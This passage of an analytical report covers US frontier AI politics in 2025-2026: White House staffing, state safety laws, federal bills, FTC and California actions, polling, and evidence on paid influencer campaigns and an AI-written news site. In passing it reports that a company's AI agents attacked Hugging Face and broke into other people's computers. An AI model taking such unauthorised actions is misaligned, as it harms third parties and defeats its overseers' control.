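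Congress had not passed a frontier AI law, so the deadline presumably rests on presidential authority and on what companies would risk by refusing. A hurried audit may also find little, because auditors need time to understand a company's models and access to its staff, and few auditing firms have experience with this work. Still, the demand goes well beyond the June order, which required nothing from developers.

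No published account shows who persuaded Trump to change course. Mythos, the OpenAI attack and the coming elections all gave him reasons to do so. The companies' leaders met with him in the week before the announcement, and two of them had publicly asked for some kind of approval process. If that meeting persuaded him, the decision is also evidence of business influence, but from companies that disagreed with Sacks.

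### Staff changes in the White House

The investors' network had also lost its people inside the White House. Sacks gave up his post in March. Sriram Krishnan's departure became public in June, while Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Such stakes, like the government's stake in Intel, would be hard to reconcile with Andreessen's manifesto.

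Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, then ran AI policy. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, which means she took on the role at about the time Sacks left. She had already overruled Sacks once, over who would host the launch of the AI Action Plan.

Wiles also left after Republicans lost control of Congress. Whisnant (2026), in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*, reported that on 6 November Trump named her deputy, Stephen Miller, as chief of staff and moved her to his political operation. Two weeks later Sean Cairncross resigned as national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, wrote that he wanted to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate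 in January.

Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, gives a less friendly explanation, that Miller had reportedly pushed Cairncross out for lacking the right credentials. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over temporarily during a series of technology failures, including a nationwide halt to flights. Officials said they had seen no sign of a coordinated cyberattack.

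These changes left fewer people in the White House who had worked on the June order. Cairncross's office had a part in designing the tests for frontier models, and Wiles had coordinated the agencies involved. The Information called the result a "void" that the White House was trying to fill. This gives outside advisers such as Sacks an opportunity, but it also makes existing policy easier to change in either direction.

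### State laws that the network did not stop

The states kept passing laws after Trump's December 2025 order. California's SB 53, which requires safety plans, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

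Illinois went further with a law its governor signed in July 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state had required such audits. Illinois legislators either did not expect Trump's threats to succeed or did not mind the risk.

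*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to the state laws. This consensus helps explain why states could act. A company that has written a safety plan for California can send much the same document to New York, so complying with each additional similar law costs less. This weakens a16z's complaint about 50 different sets of rules, at least while states copy one another. Illinois's audit requirement is an exception because a company cannot meet it by reusing an old document.

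### From a three-year ban to none

Congress returned to preemption in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its ban on state laws was narrower than the 2025 moratorium. The ban covered laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the draft also included a voluntary federal testing programme and a duty to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

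The draft offered both sides something they wanted. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed the part on state laws.

By December, the politics had moved further. Hashim and colleagues identify three serious frontier AI bills, none of which would override stronger state laws:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, in a version revised by Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
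- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions caused to others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. One of its three sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican.

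All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The proposed ban on state AI laws had shrunk from ten years to five during 2025, and to three in the June 2026 draft. Trahan had put her name to that draft, but her own bill six months later did not include a ban on state laws.

This is a clear defeat for the investors on the goal they cared about most, but it may not be permanent. None of the three bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Trump can veto any of the bills, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. He might also demand preemption in return for his signature.

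### Investigations and lawsuits

In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so the companies now deal with the same official as both policymaker and investigator. In November, California sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

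These actions partly follow the accelerationists' own advice, even though they look like defeats for them. The FTC and California are applying existing powers to harm that may already have occurred, as Andreessen and Sacks recommended. Such cases can still affect how companies develop AI. Anthropic said the federal inquiry could force it to change the design of its models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

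### Blocked, weakened, delayed and unaffected measures

The table sorts the main measures by what had happened to them by 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Result | Who changed it | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory federal testing before release | Blocked in June, possibly back in practice by December | Sacks, Baasch and Trump | Developers kept the legal right to refuse |
| 90-day federal review | Weakened | Sacks, AI companies and Trump | 60 days shorter, with fewer models covered |
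| Signing of the federal order | Delayed | The same people | 12 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Weakened before it was signed in 2025 | The governor | Still requires safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Frontier AI bills in Congress | Delayed | Congressional leaders; the network's part is unclear | No law so far |
| SB 53 in California and the Illinois law | Unaffected by Trump's 2025 order | Nobody | None known |
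| Demand for external safety auditors | Unaffected | Nobody | Deadline of 31 December |
| FTC inquiry and California's lawsuit | Unaffected | Nobody | None known |

The network did best when one man had to decide within days and its members could phone him. It had much less success with state legislatures, courts and independent investigators, where no single call could settle the matter. Even its best result, the June order, depended on officials not treating a voluntary review as mandatory.

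### Public opinion

In October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Only 8% held the e/acc position that AI was developing too slowly.

Other polls have produced similar results. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found more negative than positive views in each. A Quinnipiac University poll it cites, conducted in September, found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Coxon's warnings came the same month and may have raised the figure.

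People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily support a particular law, and many of them vote on other issues. They may also have different concerns, since a worker who fears for her job and a parent worried about chatbots could both say "too fast" without having heard of Mythos. But such broad unease makes it riskier for politicians to oppose AI rules and safer to propose them, and no party can dismiss it as the other side's cause.

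## Organic persuasion, coordinated campaign or business interest

By 2026 each side of the argument over AI was accusing the other of manufacturing its support. David Sacks described the alarm about AI as an organised campaign, and AI safety groups accused the industry of paying people to sound enthusiastic. There are three main explanations for the spread of accelerationist ideas since 2022:

- **Organic persuasion.** People heard the arguments, or saw people they respected adopt them, and came to agree.
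- **A coordinated campaign.** A group planned the spread and directed or paid others to take part, often without telling the audience.
- **Business interest.** Investors and founders adopted a creed that suited interests they already had.

More than one of these explanations can be true. An investor may find an argument convincing partly because acting on it would make him richer, and then pay for a campaign to promote it.

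### How to tell the explanations apart

| | Organic persuasion | Coordinated campaign | Business interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Growth follows personal contacts and news about AI | Sudden bursts before votes and other decisions | Support rises when rules threaten profits |
| Funding | Little, and mostly after the idea is popular | Money comes first and goes to people who spread the message | Owners pay for lobbying and elections |
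| Wording | Varied, with quarrels and offshoots | The same phrases, even the same mistakes | The same demands in different words |
| When belief and profit conflict | Some people keep the belief and lose money | Paid speakers stop when the money stops | People follow the profit and revise the belief |

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation. For two explanations, A and B, the rule is:

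odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence under A ÷ chance of the evidence under B)

Investors became more interested in e/acc after ChatGPT came out. This hardly helps distinguish persuasion from business interest, because ChatGPT both made people think about AI and raised the value of AI companies, so either explanation would predict the increase about equally well. A burst of posts that all contain the same rare mistake is much more informative about whether posts were coordinated, because people who write independently seldom make the same rare mistake at the same time.

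### What the founders said they wanted

Guillaume Verdon has always been open about wanting e/acc to spread. As Beff Jezos, he described it on Twitter as an optimism "virus", a "meta-religion" and "not a cult". Fridman quoted the "virus" description when he introduced Verdon on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

In a March 2023 Twitter Space transcribed by diyhpl.us, Verdon said he wanted to "spread a viral ideology of positivity" because talented friends had become depressed about the future after reading too much about AI doom. He said he had also heard of suicides. He started with the result he wanted, faster technological progress, and worked back to a culture that would produce it. He aimed it at engineers who felt crushed by bureaucracy at large technology companies, and urged them to quit and start their own.

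Bayeslord's motive was more defensive. He had read Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", about what would happen if a future invention let a few people destroy civilisation. The paper considers worldwide surveillance combined with much stronger global government as one protection. Bayeslord took this as a recommendation. It worried him more as Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and major donor to effective altruism, gained political influence. In his account, e/acc was a response to a movement that already had money and organisation.

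The speakers also discussed tactics. Amjad Masad, head of the coding company Replit, in which a16z had invested, said e/acc was still "kind of a nerdy thing" and needed a more powerful answer to the story that AI would kill everyone. Bayeslord agreed, but he expected much of the persuasion to come from ChatGPT itself, because people would grow attached to its comforts. That forecast has held up poorly in America, where most adults thought by October 2026 that AI was developing too fast.

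When Masad asked how to prevent heavy regulation, Andreessen answered, "you can try to warn people. I don't know." His answer suggests that he had no campaign planned in early 2023, though he probably would not have revealed a secret one in a public conversation.

Andreessen had a theory of how fringe ideas win power. He told listeners to "beware of scribblers" and gave the example of Lenin, who spent years in exile writing articles that few people read, until the German government sent him back to Russia in 1917 with money. Andreessen feared that AI safety writers might also find a government to back them. The comparison also fits e/acc, whose founders were obscure writers until rich investors took an interest in them.

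### Hyperstition as a reason to spread optimism

Nick Land's concept of "hyperstition", an idea that helps to make itself true, gives people a reason to spread optimism even when the evidence for it is weak. The word does not appear in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, but Verdon has since discussed it. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview for a documentary film, has a chapter called "Hyperstition vs AI Doom". Lonsdale expressed the idea in plain words when he introduced Verdon on his podcast, arguing that inspiring science fiction came before the space and digital ages because societies tend to work towards the stories they tell.

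Moore's law began as a 1965 prediction by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers came to plan around the forecast because each expected its rivals to keep up with it, and their spending helped make it come true.

A simple model shows the limits of this. Let *a* be the chance that a technology succeeds if nobody believes in it, and *c* the amount that universal belief would add to that chance. If a share *b* of people believe in it, the chance of success is

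p = a + cb

If the share of believers settles at the same level as the real chance, so that b = p, then

p = a / (1 − c)

With *a* at 10% and *c* at 80 percentage points, the chance of success rises to 50%. If *a* is zero, the chance stays at zero, because belief can only multiply a possibility that already exists.

Fear can work in the same way. If enough engineers expect AI to end badly, fewer will work on it, which is what Verdon wanted to prevent. But hyperstition also makes optimists' predictions less reliable, because people who think predicting success helps bring it about have a reason to predict it whatever they privately expect.

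People who use the word "hyperstition" did not necessarily learn it from e/acc. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) lists hyperstition, along with Buddhism and the end of the world, among the themes of two long conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

### Open recruitment and secret direction

Preachers, advertisers and novelists all want their ideas to spread, and some of them study how to do it. A secret campaign also requires someone to tell other people what to say, or pay them to say it, and hide this from the audience.

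The e/acc founders recruited openly. Jezos wrote in the May 2022 announcement, quoted in The New Atlantis, "We hope you join us in this new endeavour." The *Notes* end by inviting readers to the founders' Twitter Spaces.

People who joined e/acc brought their own views rather than repeating a set message. By September 2023 it had so many varieties that one user, in a tweet reproduced by Studio Dirt, joked that anyone claiming to be Jezos should "name 10 e/acc forks". The supporter behind Turing Church already held similar opinions, and adopted the name after looking for reasons not to and finding none.

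In the March 2023 Space, Verdon argued for wider ownership of computing power and for building AI hardware on "completely different substrates". Because he used a pseudonym, listeners could not tell that he had started an AI hardware company, Extropic, the year before. He failed to disclose this interest, but that does not show that he was directing anyone else. He may also have founded the company because of his beliefs, rather than adopting them to help the company.

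### Who paid for Extropic

Some of Extropic's first money came from Verdon himself. While at Google, he had started a side business selling NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that are usually for online images. It began as an April Fools' joke but made real money.

In December 2023, Extropic announced its first large investment, a $14.1 million round led by the venture capital firm Kindred Ventures. The announcement came about 19 months after the first e/acc posts and a few days after Forbes identified Verdon as Jezos. Start-ups often receive money months before they announce it, so some investors probably backed him while the public knew him only as Jezos. Even so, the movement had begun to spread before there was much investment to fund it.

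Extropic's investors were buying shares in a hardware company, and there is no evidence that they paid for posts about e/acc. A little of the company's money did reach the movement when Extropic sponsored the "Keep AI Open" party in November 2023. Verdon's fame may also have helped him raise money, in which case the company got more help from the movement than it gave.

### Paid influencers and artificial reporters

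The evidence of paid and directed messages begins in late 2025, more than three years after the first e/acc posts. Much of it concerns Leading the Future, the super PAC network funded by Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

OpenAI's role in the network is disputed. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's political strategist, was one of several people who advised on creating it. In a statement on 1 June 2026, quoted by Revolving Door Project, OpenAI said that it "does not direct the activities" of the network. The two accounts may both be true, because someone can advise on setting up a group without then running it. Some OpenAI researchers were relieved by the statement, including Jason Wolfe, who said he disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future.

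The clearest case of payment involves Build American AI, the network's non-profit. In October 2025, it was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation of AI, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The newsletter article *The Influence Machine* recounts that in April 2026 a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI. Build American AI supplied the brief, and one of its sample scripts ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

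The agency wanted influencers with left-of-centre audiences, and viewers would not have learned who was paying. This was a coordinated campaign. It also suggests that the message was not already spreading among those viewers, since there would otherwise have been little need to pay influencers to promote it.

The evidence is less complete for a burst of posts on X in January 2026. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, published by the AI safety group The Midas Project, collected attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act by a dozen conservative accounts. The bill would have let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to America's adversaries. The posts began the day after Trump formally approved Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China, and all appeared within little more than a day. Seven of the accounts said the bill would strip Trump of power. Several described it as the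 work of Democrats, though every sponsor was a Republican. Sacks, then AI czar, replied "Correct" to one of the posts.

Two of the posts also misspelled "AI" as "Al", with a lowercase L. If one writer in 1,000 made this mistake independently, the chance of finding it in at least two of twelve posts would be about 1 in 15,000, so some copying is almost certain. But one account posted three hours after the other and could have copied it, or both could have used the same memo without being paid to.

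The article acknowledges that payment is unproven, but notes that several of the accounts seem to have joined earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers. Influenceable and Nvidia did not respond to questions for the article. Nvidia had the most to gain from the bill's defeat, and the posts defended the president's authority over trade, which has little to do with e/acc.

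According to Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, a similar burst began on 22 February, this time against a Florida bill to regulate large data centres.

Two months later Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, investigated Acutus, a news site launched in December 2025. An AI-writing detector classed 69% of its 94 articles as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly AI-generated. The site's public code included a button for generating a draft and settings for an "AI interviewer". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI received an interview request from an Acutus reporter called Michael Chen, who almost certainly does not exist. An automated reviewer marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, but the site published them anyway.

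Johnston suspects that Leading the Future paid for some of this. His argument has several steps:

1. The president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, promoted articles from the site, and many articles matched the interests of the firm's clients.
2. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client.
3. The chief executive of Targeted Victory co-founded Leading the Future.
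4. The site's articles on AI repeat the network's arguments.

Futurism found the links striking but "not a smoking gun". Even if Novus runs the site, Targeted Victory has other clients who might have hired it. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI, and others favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican candidates. That mix looks more like the work of a public relations firm with many customers than an accelerationist project. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and OpenAI have distanced themselves from the site. The site probably persuaded few people, since only four posts on X had linked to it.

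In June 2026 Johnston's group and the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported on anonymous accounts that mocked critics of the AI industry. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, a newsletter from a campaign group, says in its headline that the super PAC paid for these accounts. But it reports only that the reporters tied the accounts to people connected with Leading the Future, and that one of the super PAC network's leaders and an OpenAI executive shared the accounts' posts. These links are evidence of approval, and perhaps of cooperation, but they don't show that the super PAC paid for the accounts.

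Johnston also accuses Build American AI of astroturfing, which means presenting paid or directed advocacy as spontaneous support. The group claims nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, whom it found through heavy advertising. Many of them may sincerely agree with it, but "grassroots" is misleading because a company-funded group paid for the advertising that recruited them.

Johnston is not a neutral investigator, since he leads a group that campaigns on AI safety and one of the anonymous accounts had attacked him personally. But readers can check his strongest evidence because the posts and the site's code were public.

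None of these campaigns used the e/acc founders' arguments about physics, or even the movement's name. They are connected to e/acc through a few donors, above all Andreessen and Lonsdale, who had praised it two or three years earlier. The campaigns show that rich accelerationists were willing to pay for persuasion in 2026, but not that anyone paid for it in 2022.

### The same tests for AI safety groups

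Critics had found signs of organisation in the AI safety movement much earlier. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely tied to effective altruism, was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service to work on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared the fellows would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing and towards rules that suited the leading AI companies.

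Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and that it had not played an active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

A foundation can influence policy without giving orders. If it pays for fellowships on the dangers of AI, more people in Washington will know about those dangers, and some of them will help write laws. This was organised patronage rather than astroturfing, because the foundation published its grants and the congressional offices chose to take the fellows and could ignore their advice. The investors gained influence in a similar way when their friends and former colleagues took jobs in the White House, though those officials had more power than congressional fellows.

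The safety movement also had more money at the start. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. A year later, e/acc was four people with Twitter accounts. By the tests of timing and funding, AI safety in 2022 looked more like an organised campaign than e/acc did. It looked less like one by the test of wording, because people who worried about AI disagreed in public about whether to pause it, license it or make developers liable for harm.

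In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay about the risks of AI by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered that Anthropic agreed with the administration on most AI policy, and that the main requirements of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, did not apply to firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

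This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, but it doesn't fully answer Sacks. A company that already writes safety plans has an advantage over large rivals that don't, so Anthropic could be sincere and still benefit.

OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk was behind some of its critics. During its legal fight with him in 2025, it sent subpoenas to advocacy groups that had opposed its plan to become a for-profit company. In one, it asked Calvin for documents about any communications with Musk. OpenAI called this a routine step in litigation, according to *The Influence Machine*. Calvin accused the company of trying to imply that Musk was behind all its critics.

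Fake accounts have also appeared among the industry's opponents, though nobody has traced them to safety groups. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert network of Chinese origin that used ChatGPT to produce material against American data centres. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reports that X found a similar effort. X identified 200,000 suspect accounts, 200 of which had posted about data centres.

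OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if people thought that opposition to them came from China. But according to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, OpenAI reported that the network of a few hundred fake accounts had gained little traction, and gave it the lowest rating on a scale of how far such campaigns spread. The same article cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans opposed a data centre near them than a nuclear power plant, and a few hundred fake accounts cannot explain an opinion that common.

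By the summer of 2026, both sides were running well-funded campaigns. Safety groups had spent nearly $28 million on elections by late June, compared with $22 million by the other side, according to Fortune (2026).

### When belief and profit conflict

The most useful cases for separating belief from business interest are those in which people's beliefs would cost them money. The clearest one comes from the side that wants regulation. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000, or about $31,000 each, to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes the network their company's president helped to fund. OpenAI staff commonly own shares in the company, so these donors were probably funding a push for rules that could reduce their own wealth.

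No equally clear example has come to light among the investors who promoted acceleration. Sacks sold a large part of his holdings to take a government job, but conflict-of-interest law gave him little choice, and he kept hundreds of other investments. Andreessen and Horowitz stayed loyal to Trump through tariffs and visa fees that hurt start-ups, which makes commercial sense only if access to the president was worth more to them than those policies cost.

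Andreessen's support for open models is harder to classify. His firm, a16z, has invested in OpenAI, which sells access to closed models and loses customers if good open ones are free. If he were thinking only of that investment, he would want restrictions on open models. But a16z has also invested in the open-source developer Mistral and in many start-ups that would like free models to build on, so almost any position he took would help some of his companies and hurt others. His business interests therefore cannot predict his opinion without figures for how much each investment is worth to him.

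OpenAI changed its position on regulation more than once. In 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that companies should need a licence to develop AI above a certain level of capability. *The Influence Machine* notes that the idea no longer appeared in the company's public advocacy by early 2025, after Lehane had joined and Trump had won. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state laws. By September 2026 Altman was again asking for some kind of government approval.

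This looks like a company following its interests, but political conditions and the technology changed over the same period. An honest person might also have wanted licences in 2023, given up when Congress showed no interest, and returned to the idea after his company's agents broke into other people's computers.

In March 2023, Musk signed the letter calling for a pause and incorporated xAI, an AI company that would have benefited if its rivals had stopped. The next year he supported SB 1047, although it would have applied to xAI. Signing the letter could reflect sincere fear, self-interest or both, but his support for the bill fits sincere fear better.

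### How investors profit from a story about the future

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a more general version of the business explanation. He uses the term "deep hype" for the promises made about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but promises to transform civilisation in the distant future are very hard to disprove, so they can attract money for much longer.

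He argues that these promises work through "sociotechnical fictions", stories about technologies that do not exist yet. People take the stories seriously because they come from scientists and engineers. The stories attract investment, which makes them look more plausible and attracts more investors. Venture capital depends on this process because it funds companies long before they make a profit. His main example of an investor with political ambitions is Andreessen, whom he cites for the Techno-Optimist Manifesto.

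The process resembles hyperstition, except that in Land's version the technology eventually arrives. An early investor can profit even if it never does, provided a later investor believes the story and buys his shares at a higher price. A fund that buys a stake for $10 million and sells it three years later for $50 million makes $40 million, whatever the company goes on to build.

The theory explains why investors would like optimistic stories, but it is less good at explaining why they would like e/acc in particular. Belsunces Gonçalves also counts longtermists among the people who promote AGI, because warnings about an all-powerful AI make the technology sound valuable too. If optimism and fear both serve investors' interests, those interests alone cannot explain why Andreessen chose one and Anthropic the other. His paper is also theoretical, interpreting selected statements by industry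 leaders without testing whether such stories changed anybody's investments.

### Judging each stage separately

The summer of 2023, when investors began to put "e/acc" in their profiles, is the hardest stage to judge. They had heard the founders' arguments and could see their peers adopting the label. AI companies were also rising in value just as governments started to discuss rules for them. Andreessen already wanted faster growth, but he did not need a Twitter joke to defend his investments. Business interest explains his policy aims better than it explains his choice of this odd label, which was probably influenced more by the people he was talking to.

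| Stage | Evidence for organic persuasion | Evidence for a coordinated campaign | Evidence for business interest | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts, 2022 to early 2023 | Tiny public conversations, open invitations, varied wording | None beyond the founders' own planning | Verdon had started Extropic | Mostly organic persuasion |
| Investors adopt the label, 2023 | Public talks with the founders, example of peers | None known | AI investments rose in value as the first rules appeared | Business interest for the policy aims, persuasion for the label |
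| Private chats, 2020 to 2025 | Members argued at length and influenced one another | One report of "ad hoc assignments"; most messages are missing | Many members had similar investments | Persuasion among people with shared interests; coordination uncertain |
| Appointments, from late 2024 | No sign that belief in e/acc decided any of them | Investors interviewed candidates | Investors wanted officials who favoured light regulation | Personal ties and business interest |
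| Federal policy, from 2025 | Many Republicans already opposed AI rules | Lobbying, mostly in the open | Nvidia won permission for chip sales it had asked for | Business interest for chip sales; party politics for the repeal of Biden's order |
| Super PACs, from August 2025 | Donors may sincerely believe in their cause | Central planning and some hidden donors | Donors' companies would gain from lighter rules | A coordinated campaign for business interests |
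| Influencers and artificial reporters, from December 2025 | Little, since some speakers worked from scripts | Offers of payment in one case, copied text in another, suspicious links in others | Nvidia and AI companies had the most to gain | Coordinated in at least one case, probably in more |
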